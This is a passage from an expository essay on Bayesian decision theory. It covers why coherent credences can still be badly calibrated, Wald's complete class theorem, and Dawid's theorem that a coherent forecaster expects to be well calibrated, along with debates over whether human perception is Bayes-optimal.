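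In *Accuracy and Coherence*, Joyce uses dominance to argue that incoherent credences are defective as beliefs, whether or not anyone bets on them. The argument needs a measure of accuracy that everyone has reason to accept. Ben Levinstein objects that how much a belief matters can depend on which state is actual. For example, your beliefs about a stranger's well-being matter much more to you if you later fall in love with that person. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011), weights that vary this way make the measure improper, and the dominance argument then fails.

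### Coherent and wrong

Suppose the forecast is for a desert where the true probability of rain is 0.01. A forecaster with a credence of 0.99 in rain and 0.01 in no rain is coherent, so no other forecast dominates theirs. The opposite forecast, in the last row of the table, is far better on almost every day, but it doesn't dominate because the first forecast does better if it rains.

Averaged over the true probabilities, the penalty is about 1.94 for the forecaster who expects rain and 0.02 for the one who doesn't. The incoherent pair of 0.6 and 0.6 has a penalty of 0.52, so making credences coherent doesn't necessarily bring them closer to the truth. The theorem guarantees only that for each incoherent forecast, some coherent forecast beats it. An agent who moved from 0.6 and 0.6 to 0.99 and 0.01 would become coherent but much less accurate.

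The guarantee about bets is limited in the same way. The coherent forecaster will pay 0.99 for a ticket worth 1 if it rains, and loses 0.98 on average. The incoherent agent loses only 0.2 on its pair of tickets. Coherence rules out only losses that are logically certain, so it allows a bet that loses on 99 days out of 100.

In a comment printed with Dawid's paper, the statistician Joseph Kadane calls coherence "a very mild set of constraints". He imagines a person who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and sure that it won't on every even-numbered day. These beliefs are coherent, but Kadane expects that within a few days something would happen to which the person had given probability zero.

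Some philosophers would rule out such certainty by strengthening the definition of coherence. Abner Shimony and John Kemeny proposed that an agent should also refuse any bet that could lose but never win. An agent who follows this rule never gives probability zero to anything possible, a requirement that the statistician Dennis Lindley named Cromwell's rule. Cromwell's rule is hard to apply when there are infinitely many possibilities. For example, a dart that hits a board must land on some exact point, even though each point seems to have probability zero.

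Cromwell's rule wouldn't help much here even if it always worked. Suppose Kadane's forecaster has a credence of 0.99 in rain on odd days and 0.01 on even days. These credences satisfy the rule, and because the forecaster treats the days as independent, no record of past weather will change them. If it rains on 30% of days whatever the date, the forecasts are wrong every day. By Dawid's theorem, the forecaster still expects to be well calibrated in the long run.

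The forecaster's actions can also be Bayes-optimal. Suppose the loss is 9 for being caught in the rain without an umbrella and 1 for carrying one on a dry day. The threshold is then 0.1, as in the treatment example. The forecaster takes an umbrella on odd days and leaves it behind on even days. The regret is zero on odd days, because a well-informed person would also take an umbrella, and 2 on even days, as it was for the physician who wrongly withheld treatment.

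### Savage's axioms and rational belief

Gilboa and colleagues conclude from the case of the deluded graduate student that Savage's axioms are not sufficient for rational belief. The student's certainty breaks Cromwell's rule, but the delusion doesn't require certainty. Suppose the student's credence in being brilliant is 0.9999, and the student thinks brilliant candidates fail the exams 5% of the time and others fail 90% of the time. After failing, the student's credence is still about 0.998.

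Gilboa and colleagues think economists came to accept such beliefs by treating them like tastes. Economists don't judge what people like, so long as their preferences are consistent, and they extended the same tolerance to beliefs. But beliefs can conflict with evidence, and tastes can't. You may like or dislike the smell of tobacco without being irrational, but it is irrational to believe that smoking has no harmful effects.

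Gilboa and colleagues also argue that the axioms aren't necessary for rationality. Suppose you have tossed one coin 1,000 times and seen 500 heads, and you are then given another coin you know nothing about. An agent with a single probability distribution must give each coin some probability of heads, and symmetry suggests 0.5 for both, though only the first coin's 0.5 is based on evidence from tosses. Many people would rather bet on the coin they know, whether the bet is on heads or on tails. No coherent credences fit both preferences, since the unknown coin would need a probability below 0.5 for both heads and tails.

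Instead of a single prior, an agent can use a set of priors and judge each action by its lowest expected utility over the set. If the unknown coin's probability of heads could be anything from 0 to 1, a ticket that pays 1 on heads has a worst-case value of 0, and so does a ticket that pays 1 on tails. For the known coin, both tickets are worth about 0.5. Such an agent can avoid a Dutch book, because the sure-loss argument assumes that the agent will buy or sell a ticket at the same price, while this agent buys only at a low price and sells only at a high one.

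A Bayesian can answer that the two coins differ in how the agent's credences respond to new evidence. If the agent starts with a uniform prior over each coin's probability of heads, its credence in heads on the next toss is $(r+1)/(n+2)$ after $r$ heads in $n$ tosses. Ten heads in a row would move this credence from 0.5 to about 0.92 for the unknown coin, but only to about 0.505 for the known one. The Bayesian can therefore represent the amount of evidence, but a single bet depends only on the credence for the next toss, which doesn't show that amount.

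The coins also have an obvious symmetry that most real questions lack. Gilboa and colleagues give the example of an impending war. Past wars aren't repetitions of one experiment, so their frequency is a poor guide, and we know too much about war and peace to treat them as equally likely. In such cases, they think it can be more rational to admit that you have no precise probability than to make one up.

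Savage's axioms don't allow this, because they require a preference between any two acts. Gilboa and colleagues point out that this requirement, called completeness, differs from the other main axioms because it requires a preference without giving you a reason for one. With transitivity, for example, you can combine a reason to prefer $f$ to $g$ and a reason to prefer $g$ to $h$ into a reason to prefer $f$ to $h$.

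If Gilboa and colleagues are right, some rational agents have no single prior, and the Bayes-optimal action isn't defined for them until they adopt one. An agent who invents a prior just to get an answer can act Bayes-optimally given that prior, but the action is no better supported than the prior.

### Should rationality require more than coherence?

Subjective Bayesians accept any coherent prior. The philosopher Colin Howson defends this by comparing probability with deductive logic. Logic determines what follows from your premises and whether they are consistent, but not whether they are true. Likewise, the laws of probability constrain how your credences fit together, but don't determine which prior you should start from. Subjectivists concede that a Bayes-optimal agent can be badly calibrated, but would say this is no more an objection to Bayesian reasoning than a false premise is to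 logic.

A drawback of this view is that coherence alone doesn't determine how you should learn from experience. If you see 100 ravens and all are black, whether you should become more confident that the next one will be black depends on your prior, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Bayesian epistemology explains. Someone who is sure that exactly 100 of the 101 ravens in an aviary are black will, after seeing 100 black ones, become certain that the last one is white.

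Comesaña objects in *A Plea for Falsehoods* that subjective Bayesianism permits even a high credence that the moon is made of cheese. Updating can produce any coherent conclusion, however absurd, from some prior. One such prior gives the evidence a credence of 0.5 and divides that 0.5 among the states in which the evidence is true, in the same proportions as the desired conclusion. Updating on the evidence then gives exactly that conclusion. A person who acts on such beliefs will keep failing to get what they want, and a subjective Bayesian can only attribute this to bad luck.

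Comesaña thinks that a rational belief can be false. Suppose a friend has told you that they will go to the cinema if it rains and to the park if it doesn't. Meeting your friend has a utility of 9, being alone in the park 8, and being alone at the cinema 1. If your credence in rain is 0.9 and you believe your friend, going to the cinema has an expected utility of 8.2 and going to the park has 8.1, so you go to the cinema. It rains, but your friend goes to the park anyway. Your belief about your friend's plans was false, but Comesaña argues that it was rational and made your choice rational too.

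The example also shows that the Bayes-optimal action can depend on which states an agent leaves out. Because you believe your friend, you ignore the possibility that it rains and your friend is in the park. If you thought there was a 10% chance that your friend wouldn't keep to the plan, the cinema's expected utility would fall to 7.56 and the park's would rise to 8.18, so going to the cinema is Bayes-optimal only if you trust your friend almost completely.

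Comesaña's view supports the separation between good decisions and accurate beliefs, but it also requires the credences behind a rational action to be rational themselves. If your credence of 0.9 in rain came from a Ouija board, going to the cinema would still be Bayes-optimal, but on this view you wouldn't be acting rationally. The philosopher Derek Parfit held instead that even an irrational belief can make an action rational. Someone who agrees with Parfit can ask what a person with irrational beliefs should do. Comesaña accepts that nothing such a person does will be fully rational, but thinks this is tolerable because the person can get out of that position by forming beliefs on better grounds.

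Objective Bayesians put further limits on the prior. One proposal, the Principle of Indifference, is that an agent should give equal credence to possibilities that its evidence doesn't distinguish. For a die that looks symmetrical, each face gets a probability of 1/6. The principle is harder to apply when there are several ways to divide up the possibilities. Suppose you know only that a square's sides are between 1 and 4 centimetres long. If you spread your credence evenly over lengths, the probability that the sides are shorter than 2 centimetres is 1/3. If you spread it evenly over areas, from 1 to 16 square centimetres, the probability is 1/5. Harold Jeffreys and Edwin Jaynes looked for a prior that doesn't depend on the unit of measurement. Their method gives the range from 1 to 2 centimetres the same probability as the range from 2 to 4, because each is a doubling, so the probability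 is 1/2.

Even when the principle gives a clear answer, that answer reflects the agent's evidence. If the die is secretly loaded and lands on six half the time, the agent may reasonably assign six a credence of 1/6, but that credence will be badly calibrated.

Comesaña discusses a stricter theory by Timothy Williamson, in which there is only one correct initial probability function. A rational agent updates that function on everything it knows, and since nobody can know a falsehood, its evidence is always true. This can help an agent correct some mistakes. Suppose you see what looks like one red ball and one black ball go into an urn, then draw a ball 10,000 times, putting it back each time, and it is always black. If you had updated on "there is a red ball in the urn", ordinary Bayesian updating would leave you certain of it forever. On Williamson's theory, you no longer know there is a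 red ball, so you return to the initial function and update it only on what you still know. But true evidence can support a false prediction, as when it stays dry after a reliable forecast of rain, so this theory doesn't guarantee accurate credences either.

Lewis's Principal Principle, the rule that credences should match known chances, is the constraint that most connects credences with the facts. *The Principal Principle does not imply the Principle of Indifference* (2017) calls people who require coherence but reject this principle "Radical Subjective Bayesians". If an agent follows the principle and knows the chances, its credences equal the true probabilities and its Bayes-optimal actions have no regret. This condition is demanding, since an agent can be coherent without knowing any chances.

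A forecast can avoid being dominated and still depart from known chances. Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson have questioned whether arguments from accuracy alone can accommodate the demands of evidence, a dispute that Meacham examines. Suppose an agent knows that the chance of rain is 0.2, and has a credence of 0.2 in rain but only 0.7 in no rain. A forecast of 0.25 and 0.75 dominates this pair because it has a lower Brier penalty in both states, but it departs from the known chance. The forecast that matches the chance, 0.2 and 0.8, does better than the original if it stays dry and worse if it rains, so it doesn't dominate. Richard Pettigrew and Joyce reply that arguments from accuracy can also support the demands of evidence. One way is to average the penalties using the known chance instead of comparing them state by state. The average penalty is then 0.33 for the original pair, 0.325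 for 0.25 and 0.75, and 0.32 for 0.2 and 0.8, which is the lowest average any forecast can reach.

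## Why almost any behaviour is Bayes-optimal for some belief

A coherent agent can start from almost any prior. Similarly, an observer can explain almost any pattern of behaviour as Bayes-optimal by attributing a suitable belief to the agent. Calling behaviour Bayes-optimal therefore means little until the observer has found out the agent's beliefs and losses independently of that behaviour.

### Wald's complete class theorem

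A decision rule assigns an action to each possible observation. Its risk in a given state is its expected loss over the observations that state might produce. One rule dominates another if its risk is no higher in any state and lower in at least one. A rule is admissible if no other rule dominates it, which is roughly analogous to a forecast not being accuracy-dominated.

In the earlier physician example, the test is positive for 90% of people with the disease and 20% of people without it, and the losses are 9 for a missed case and 1 for a needless treatment. Apart from randomising, the physician has four possible rules for deciding whom to treat.

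| Rule | Risk if the patient has the disease | Risk if the patient is healthy | Prior credences in disease that make it Bayes-optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always treat | 0 | 1 | 0.47 or more |
| Treat if the test is positive | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.024 to 0.47 |
| Never treat | 9 | 0 | 0.024 or less |
| Treat if the test is negative | 8.1 | 0.8 | None |

Treating only the patients who test negative is inadmissible, because treating only those who test positive has a lower risk in both states. It is also the only rule in the table that no prior makes optimal. The statistician Abraham Wald proved that these two properties are linked. When there are finitely many states, a rule is admissible if and only if it is Bayes-optimal for some prior that gives every state a positive probability (Rougier, *Statistical Decision Theory*, 2017). The version in Shaw's *Statistical Inference Lecture Four* (2019)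 also requires finitely many possible observations. The set of actions should be finite too, since otherwise an admissible rule may be optimal only for a prior that gives some states zero probability.

The proof is easiest to follow on a graph where each rule is a point, with its risk for diseased patients on the horizontal axis and its risk for healthy patients on the vertical axis. The physician can also choose between rules at random to reach any point between them, so the achievable risks fill a four-sided shape with the rules at its corners. A rule that dominates another lies below it, to its left, or both. The admissible rules are therefore the ones on the lower-left edge, which runs from "always treat" through "treat if positive" to "never treat".

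If the physician has a prior credence $p$ in disease, rules with the same expected loss lie on a straight line with slope $-p/(1-p)$. The Bayes-optimal rule is the first point of the shape that such a line touches as it slides up from below. A high $p$ makes the line steep, so it touches the shape at "always treat", and a low $p$ makes it nearly flat, so it touches at "never treat".

We can find a prior for an admissible rule by considering all the points that would dominate it, whether or not the physician can achieve them. This region and the shape of achievable risks are both convex, and they meet only at the rule. The separating hyperplane theorem, which *Aggregation of Pareto optimal models* (2021) uses in its version of the proof, then guarantees that a straight line fits between them. The slope of the line gives the prior. With three states the line becomes a plane, and the argument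 works the same way for any finite number of states.

Many lines fit at a corner, so many priors are consistent with the same behaviour. An observer who sees the physician treat exactly the patients who test positive can infer only that the prior is between 0.024 and 0.47. Physicians with priors of 0.03 and 0.4 treat the same patients, even though they disagree greatly about how common the disease is.

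Admissibility also doesn't make a rule good in practice. Rougier warns that an admissible rule need not dominate an inadmissible one. If only one patient in 1,000 has the disease, the admissible rule "always treat" loses 0.999 per patient on average, compared with 0.807 for the inadmissible "treat if negative" and 0.009 for never treating.

### An estimator that ignores the data

Suppose someone must estimate a coin's probability of heads from ten tosses, with squared error as the penalty, and always answers 0.7 without looking at the tosses. This rule is admissible. If the true probability is 0.7, its risk is zero, and another rule could match that only by answering 0.7 after every possible sequence of tosses, which would make it the same rule.

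The rule is also Bayes-optimal for someone who is already certain that the probability is 0.7, since no sequence of tosses can change that belief. If answers must be rounded to one decimal place, a credence close enough to 1 has the same effect.

A more sensible person answers with the proportion of heads. If the true probability is $\theta$, that answer has a risk of $\theta(1-\theta)/10$, while always answering 0.7 has a risk of $(\theta-0.7)^2$. The fixed answer does better only when $\theta$ is between about 0.54 and 0.82. For a coin that lands heads 30% of the time, the fixed answer has a risk of 0.16, compared with 0.021 for the proportion of heads.

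*Aggregation of Pareto optimal models* notes that when there are infinitely many states, admissible rules may be only limits of Bayes-optimal ones. Suppose you measure an unknown quantity once, with normally distributed noise of variance 1, and report the raw measurement. No prior makes this exactly optimal under squared error. With a normal prior centred on zero, the Bayes-optimal estimate shrinks the measurement towards zero, by about 1% if the prior's variance is 100. As that variance grows without limit, the estimate approaches the raw measurement. *Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals* (2021) restores the connection between admissibility and Bayes optimality by allowing priors that use infinitely small numbers.

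The theorem does exclude some widely accepted behaviour. If you measure three or more unrelated quantities in this way and add up the squared errors, the raw measurements are no longer admissible estimates, because an estimator that shrinks them all towards a common point has a lower total risk whatever the true values are. Rougier reports that this result, known as Stein's paradox, caused consternation when it appeared, though statisticians still widely use the method it showed to be inadmissible.

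### How stakes can disguise beliefs

In Wald's theorem, the loss function is fixed and only the prior varies. An observer who doesn't know the loss function can vary both to explain someone's choices, so even a complete record of those choices may not reveal what the person believes.

Suppose Ana has a credence of 0.5 in rain. She loses 9 if she is caught in the rain without an umbrella and 1 if she carries one on a dry day. Ben has a credence of 0.2 in rain, but everything matters 2.5 times as much to him as to Ana when it rains and 0.625 times as much when it is dry, so his losses are 22.5 and 0.625.

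| | Expected loss of taking an umbrella | Expected loss of leaving it |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | 0.5 × 9 = 4.5 |
| Ben | 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5 | 0.2 × 22.5 = 4.5 |

They agree about umbrellas, and they would agree about everything else that depends on the weather. Ben's lower credence in rain exactly offsets his higher stakes in it, since 0.2 × 2.5 = 0.5, and the same happens for dry weather, since 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. In general, for any positive numbers $k_s$,

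$$\sum_s c(s)\,u(s,a)=\sum_s\frac{c(s)}{k_s}\,\big[k_s\,u(s,a)\big].$$

If the new weights $c(s)/k_s$ add up to 1, they are coherent credences, and with the rescaled utilities they give every action the same expected utility as before.

Betting doesn't reveal the difference between Ana's and Ben's beliefs. Ana will pay up to 0.5 for a ticket worth 1 if it rains, and so will Ben, because he thinks rain is unlikely but would value the money more if it rained. A proper scoring rule fails for the same reason. If Ben cares 2.5 times as much about penalty points when it rains and 0.625 times as much when it is dry, his best report is 0.5, not his true credence of 0.2.

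New evidence doesn't make their choices differ either. Suppose Ana and Ben hear a forecast that is twice as likely before a wet day as before a dry one. Ana's credence rises to 2/3 and Ben's to 1/3. All of Ben's expected losses are now 1.25 times Ana's, so they still rank every action in the same order.

We can rule this out by assuming that utility doesn't depend on the state, so that a given outcome is worth the same whether it rains or not. All the $k_s$ must then be equal, and since the credences have to add up to 1, each $k_s$ must be 1. The assumption is plausible for a small bet between friends, but much less so for a farmer who needs money most in wet years, when the crop fails.

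Savage's claim that choices determine a unique probability distribution depends on this assumption. Ana and Ben have the same preferences, so if hers satisfy Savage's axioms, his do too. Savage's method would assign them both a credence of 0.5, which is right for Ana but wrong for Ben. Since they never choose differently, we can't tell from their choices which of them the assumption holds for.

### Almost any change of mind can follow Bayes' rule

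Even an observer who can read people's credences directly may be unable to tell whether they are Bayesian. In *Tests of Bayesian Rationality*, Molavi (2021) imagines an observer who knows how people's actions depend on their beliefs and can infer the beliefs from the actions, so Ben's disguise no longer works. The observer sees a large population in which everyone has the same prior, faces the same decisions and receives an independent signal, and so knows exactly how often each updated credence occurs. The observer doesn't know what the signals are or how people think the signals arise.

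Suppose everyone starts with a credence of 0.5 that demand for a product is high rather than low. Later, a quarter of them have a credence of 0.8 and the rest are certain that it is high, so the average credence has risen to 0.95. These changes can be consistent with Bayes' rule. People who follow the rule can't expect their credence to rise on average, but they may be wrong about which signals they are likely to see. In Molavi's example, the following beliefs account for all of these credences.

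| | Signal A | Signal B | Signal C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credence that demand is high and this signal comes | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Credence that demand is low and this signal comes | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.4375 |
| Credence in high demand after the signal | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |

Under these beliefs, signal C has a probability of 0.4375 and would convince people that demand is low. People's later credences, weighted by how likely they think each signal is, average 0.5, as Bayes' rule requires. In fact, a quarter of people see A, the rest see B, and no one sees C.

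Molavi then makes signals A and B uninformative, so demand is high half the time whichever one people see. Their prior for demand is therefore correct, and they update on the signal without error, but those who become certain of high demand are wrong half the time. The mistake is in their model of the signals, which is misspecified, meaning that it gives no weight to the process that produces the data.

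The same trick works generally. Whatever credence people reach, the observer can suppose they thought they might instead see another signal, which would have moved them just far enough the other way. Molavi proves that with finitely many states, the only restriction is that people can't come to believe something to which their prior gave zero probability. (With infinitely many states, there must also be a limit on how many times more likely an update can make any possibility.) Even violating this restriction doesn't prove that people broke Bayes' rule if they saw a signal they had thought impossible, because the rule doesn't apply in that case. Watching people for longer, or seeing some of their signals, doesn't help as long as they may have other private information.

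In a laboratory, an experimenter can test for Bayes' rule more strictly by producing the signals and explaining to participants how they arise. If participants believe the explanation, their updated credences must average out to their prior, and the jump from 0.5 to 0.95 would show that they aren't following Bayes' rule. Knowing only which signals are possible is enough to show this. Molavi cites a result by Shmaya and Yariv that the prior must then lie within the range of the credences that the signals produce, and 0.5 doesn't lie between 0.8 and 1.

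The observer could also ask people about everything they consider relevant, including the signals. People must then get each later credence from their prior by ruling out some possibilities and scaling up the probabilities of the rest. If their model of the world contained only high and low demand, with no separate signals, their credence in high demand could only stay at 0.5 or go to 0 or 1.

### Is human perception Bayes-optimal?

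These results matter in psychology, where researchers have often described human perception as optimal or close to it. In a typical experiment, a participant sees a striped pattern and has to say whether it tilts left or right. The pattern produces a noisy internal response, which the participant must use to decide.

In *Suboptimality in perceptual decision making*, Rahnev and Denison (2018) divide a Bayesian model of this task into a likelihood (how probable each internal response is for each tilt), a prior, a cost function (also called a loss function) and a decision rule.

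Researchers can't directly observe a participant's likelihood, prior or cost function, so they usually make standard assumptions about them. They assume that the noise is normally distributed and doesn't depend on earlier trials, and that participants use the experiment's actual frequencies as their prior and its actual rewards as their cost function. Under these assumptions, a participant counts as optimal only if their beliefs about the task are accurate and their choices are right given those beliefs. Other researchers assume that the decision rule is optimal and look for a prior, likelihood or cost function that fits the participant's answers.

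Under the standard assumptions, people's decisions are often suboptimal. Rahnev and Denison review eight classes of suboptimal decisions and reanalyse an experiment in which 17 people judged tilts of 45 degrees in four sessions of 480 trials each. Participants had a significant bias towards one answer in 57 of the 68 sessions, and these biases were fairly stable from one session to the next. Averaging over a group can hide such errors because left and right biases cancel out.

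In most studies, participants also adjust too little when one tilt becomes more common or more rewarding. The optimal rule shifts by the same amount whether one tilt is three times as common as the other or correct answers about it earn three times as much, but participants usually adjust less for rewards than for frequencies. When they rate their confidence, they tend to be overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on easy ones.

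Each failure has an explanation that could make the behaviour optimal after all. People's answers often depend on the previous trial, although successive trials are unrelated. This would be sensible for someone whose prior is that the world changes slowly, as it usually does outside the laboratory. People may respond weakly to rewards because they also value being right. In many tasks they take longer to answer than would maximise their total reward, which researchers explain by saying that people care especially about accuracy. But when people search for rare targets, such as tumours in scans or weapons in luggage, they miss too many, and researchers have suggested that in these tasks they care especially about speed.

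If researchers let participants have any prior, likelihood and cost function, and judge only the decision rule, almost any behaviour counts as optimal. Rahnev and Denison describe a participant who closes her eyes and guesses. With no information, and with equal priors and costs, guessing is as good as any other strategy, so her decision rule is optimal. Like the person who always answers 0.7, she meets the standard without having to do the task.

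They also write that, for any likelihood, cost function and decision rule, some prior makes the rule optimal, and they cite the complete class theorem. This is slightly too strong, since the theorem covers only admissible rules. If the physician knows how the test works and has the losses in the example, no prior justifies treating only the patients who test negative. But a physician who thought the test worked backwards could reasonably follow that rule, and someone who didn't care about the outcome could follow any rule at all. So if the likelihood and cost function can also vary, every rule is optimal for some combination of prior, likelihood and cost function.

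### The "just-so stories" dispute

Bowers and Davis (2012), in *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience*, object mainly that Bayesian models are too flexible. They argue that modellers often choose the prior, likelihood or cost function after seeing the data, and could have explained the opposite data just as well.

Their leading example is that moving objects tend to look slower when the contrast is low, as they do to drivers in fog. In 2002, Weiss, Simoncelli and Adelson explained this as optimal inference by a visual system whose prior favours slow movement. When the image is poor, the prior has more influence and the object seems slower. They acknowledged that they had no direct evidence for this prior. Other researchers then found that fast objects can look faster at low contrast. Stocker and Simoncelli replied that the Bayesian model could fit this result too, if the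 prior rose again at high speeds.

Cost functions can be just as flexible. Football goalkeepers save more penalties if they wait to see where the ball is going, yet they usually jump early. One team of researchers suggested that goalkeepers optimise something other than saves, because they feel worse about conceding a goal if they didn't jump. Bowers and Davis find this psychologically reasonable, but point out that if goalkeepers had waited, researchers could have called that optimal too, because it minimises goals.

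Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012), in *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)*, reply that Bayesian modellers rarely aim to show that people are optimal. They compare behaviour with an optimal solution to find out what problem people might be solving, and so why they behave as they do. They argue that a specific model with a stated prior can be falsified, even though the general framework, like the germ theory of disease, can't be. They add that rival models, such as neural networks, have as many adjustable parts, which are harder to see.

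Griffiths and colleagues agree that a claim of actual optimality needs tighter constraints. As an example, they give a 2006 study in which Griffiths and Tenenbaum tested how well people predict various quantities. The two researchers collected data on how those quantities are actually distributed and used it as the prior from which they derived the model's predictions. People's answers couldn't influence the prior, so the predictions could have failed to match them.

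This is a good answer where such data exist, but it doesn't justify a prior that researchers inferred from the behaviour they wanted to explain. In *Is That What Bayesians Believe?*, Bowers and Davis reply that when a Bayesian model fits, another set of priors and likelihoods might fit equally well, so the fit is weak evidence for that model's explanation. They also doubt that the models are very useful tools, because simpler theories, in which people learn from experience without optimising, often make nearly the same predictions.

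In *Credo for optimality*, Stocker agrees that calling models optimal or suboptimal doesn't help in comparing them, but says that the search for optimal solutions has been valuable in producing them. Replying to their critics, Rahnev and Denison accept that assuming optimality can be a fruitful way to generate hypotheses about priors and costs. But researchers who assume an optimal decision rule can't then report it as a finding, and they have to test the hypotheses another way.

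A model can also fit people's behaviour well without showing that they reason as Bayesians. Levy (2023), in *Can Bayesian Models of Cognition Show That We Are (Epistemically) Rational?*, points out that current Bayesian models mostly rely on approximations. In one model of how people judge whether a tower of blocks will fall, the mind runs a rough simulation of the tower a few times and counts how often it falls. The modellers estimated that people's answers were consistent with three to seven runs. With three runs, the only possible estimates of the chance that the tower falls are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1.

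Such shortcuts can produce incoherent credences. In a later experiment, people sometimes gave a higher probability to a tower falling *and* its red blocks landing in front of the blue ones than to the tower falling. No prior can justify this, just as none can justify giving heavy rain a higher probability than rain. Defenders of the simulation model proposed that people make this error because they simulate only part of the scene. Levy accepts that this may be how the mind works, but denies that it would make people rational by Bayesian standards.

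### What would make the claim testable

A test of Bayes-optimality must allow participants to fail in a way that researchers can't explain away afterwards. Rahnev and Denison recommend stating every assumption about what participants see, believe and want, and comparing the optimal rule with plausible suboptimal ones. If the results suggest a new prior or cost function, researchers should test it in a further experiment before accepting it.

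In the tilt experiment, researchers could begin with trials in which both tilts are equally common and earn the same reward, and use these to estimate each participant's noise. They could then change the frequencies and rewards separately, tell participants about each change, and predict the answers without refitting the model. A Bayes-optimal participant answers "left" when

$$\frac{P(x\mid\text{left})}{P(x\mid\text{right})}\times\frac{P(\text{left})}{P(\text{right})}\times\frac{r_{\text{left}}}{r_{\text{right}}}\times k>1.$$

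Here $x$ is the internal response, $r$ is the reward for a correct answer, and $k$ is a private preference between the answers, like Ben's extra concern about rain. The researchers don't know $k$, so they can't tell from a single condition whether a participant who leans left has an unusual belief or an unusual preference. But if left tilts become three times as common while right answers earn three times as much, the two changes cancel, and the participant should go back to answering as in the first trials, whatever $k$ is. Someone who adjusts more to frequencies than to rewards will still lean left, and no fixed preference between the answers can explain that.

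Participants might respond weakly to a difference in rewards because they also value being right for its own sake. If being right is worth one cent to them, rewards of 3 cents and 1 cent feel like 4 and 2, a ratio of only 2 to 1. But rewards of 30 and 10 cents would then feel like 31 and 11, a ratio of about 2.8 to 1, so participants should respond almost fully when the stakes are ten times higher. If they don't, a fixed one-cent value for being right can't be the explanation.

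The rewards must also differ noticeably between good and bad rules. Rahnev and Denison describe tasks in which a wide range of rules earn nearly the same amount, so participants have little chance of finding the best one. It also helps to ask participants, before each pattern appears, how likely they think each tilt is, and to reward accurate answers in a way that doesn't depend on their feelings about left and right. If 75% of patterns tilt left, a participant who says 50% and answers accordingly has a wrong belief but may be acting Bayes-optimally, while one who says 75% but answers as if it were 50% has an accurate belief and isn't acting on it.

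## Why a Bayesian expects to be calibrated, whatever the facts

Anyone, including the forecaster, can check a weather forecaster's calibration by comparing the stated probabilities with what happened. Dawid proved in 1982 that a coherent forecaster is certain, in advance, of being well calibrated in the long run. The proof assumes nothing about the weather, so it applies even to forecasters whose beliefs about it are hopelessly wrong.

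### Forecasting with feedback

Each day, a forecaster gives a probability of rain for the next day. By then the forecaster knows whether it rained on every earlier day, and may have other information too. All the forecasts come from one coherent distribution $Q$ over everything that might happen, which the forecaster updates by Bayes' rule. Let $y_i$ be 1 if it rains on day $i$ and 0 if it doesn't. The forecast for day $i$ is

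$$q_i=\mathbb{E}_Q[y_i\mid\text{everything known on day }i-1].$$

To compare the forecasts with the weather, someone picks a test set of days. It could contain every day, every Tuesday, every day after a wet one, or every day with a forecast between 0.65 and 0.75. The only restriction is that they must decide whether each day belongs in the set before they see that day's weather. Otherwise they could pick only dry days and make almost any forecaster look bad.

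Let $\xi_i$ be 1 if day $i$ is in the test set and 0 if it isn't, and let $N_k$ be the number of test days up to day $k$. The observed frequency of rain and the average forecast on those days are

$$\bar y_k=\frac{1}{N_k}\sum_{i=1}^k\xi_i y_i,\qquad \bar q_k=\frac{1}{N_k}\sum_{i=1}^k\xi_i q_i.$$

Dawid's theorem is that, with probability one under $Q$, $\bar y_k-\bar q_k$ tends to 0 if the test set grows without limit. If the test set consists of the days with forecasts close to 0.7, the forecaster is certain that it will rain on close to 70% of them in the long run. Likewise, a forecaster who each day names a range that she believes has a 75% chance of containing the next day's temperature is certain that 75% of the ranges will contain it in the long run.

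The proof treats the forecaster's errors as winnings in a fair game. On each test day, let

$$X_i=\frac{\xi_i\,(y_i-q_i)}{N_i},$$

and let $X_i$ be 0 on other days. On day $i-1$ the forecaster already knows $\xi_i$, $N_i$ and $q_i$, and only $y_i$ is uncertain. Its expectation under $Q$ is $q_i$, so $X_i$ has an expectation of zero whatever has happened so far. A running total of such terms is called a martingale.

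The variance of $y_i$ is at most 1/4, and successive test days have $N_i=1,2,3$ and so on. The variance of the running total therefore never exceeds

$$\frac14\left(1+\frac1{2^2}+\frac1{3^2}+\dots\right)=\frac{\pi^2}{24}\approx0.41.$$

A martingale with bounded variance converges with probability one. By Kronecker's lemma, if the sum of the errors converges when the first is divided by 1, the second by 2, and so on, then the average error, $\bar y_k-\bar q_k$, tends to zero.

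We use the forecaster's own distribution $Q$ when we give $X_i$ an expectation of zero. This is true under $Q$ because the forecast is, by definition, the expectation of $y_i$ under $Q$. Suppose the weather really comes from a distribution $D$, under which the probability of rain on day $i$, given the same information, is $p_i$. The expectation of $y_i-q_i$ is then $p_i-q_i$, which may be far from zero. Repeating the proof with $D$ in place of $Q$ and $p_i$ in place of $q_i$ shows that the frequency of rain tends to match the average *true* probability on the test days. The forecaster's long-run calibration error is therefore the average of $p_i-q_i$. For the forecaster who gives rain a probability of 0.99 on odd days when the true probability is 0.3, the error on those days settles at −0.69, an outcome that has probability zero under $Q$.

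### Eighty days in a hundred

Dawid gives the example of a forecaster who states a median each day for the next day's maximum temperature in Denver. The forecaster thinks the temperature is equally likely to be above or below the median. Suppose it is above on 80 of the first 100 days. An onlooker would conclude that the medians are too low.

A coherent forecaster can't agree, because on each day the forecaster's credence that the temperature would exceed the median was 0.5, given everything known the day before, including all the earlier results. By the forecaster's credences, the results are like independent tosses of a fair coin, which lands heads at least 80 times in only about one in 1.8 billion sets of 100 tosses. The forecaster must still treat the record as chance, and has a credence of exactly 0.5 that tomorrow's temperature will exceed tomorrow's median.

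If $Q$ treats hot days as a sign of more hot days, the forecaster will raise the medians after a hot spell. But each new median already takes the record into account, so the forecaster's credence that the temperature will exceed it is again 0.5. Suppose the forecaster bets 1 at even odds each day that the temperature won't exceed the median. If the temperature keeps exceeding the median on 80% of days, the forecaster loses 0.6 a day on average while regarding every bet as fair.

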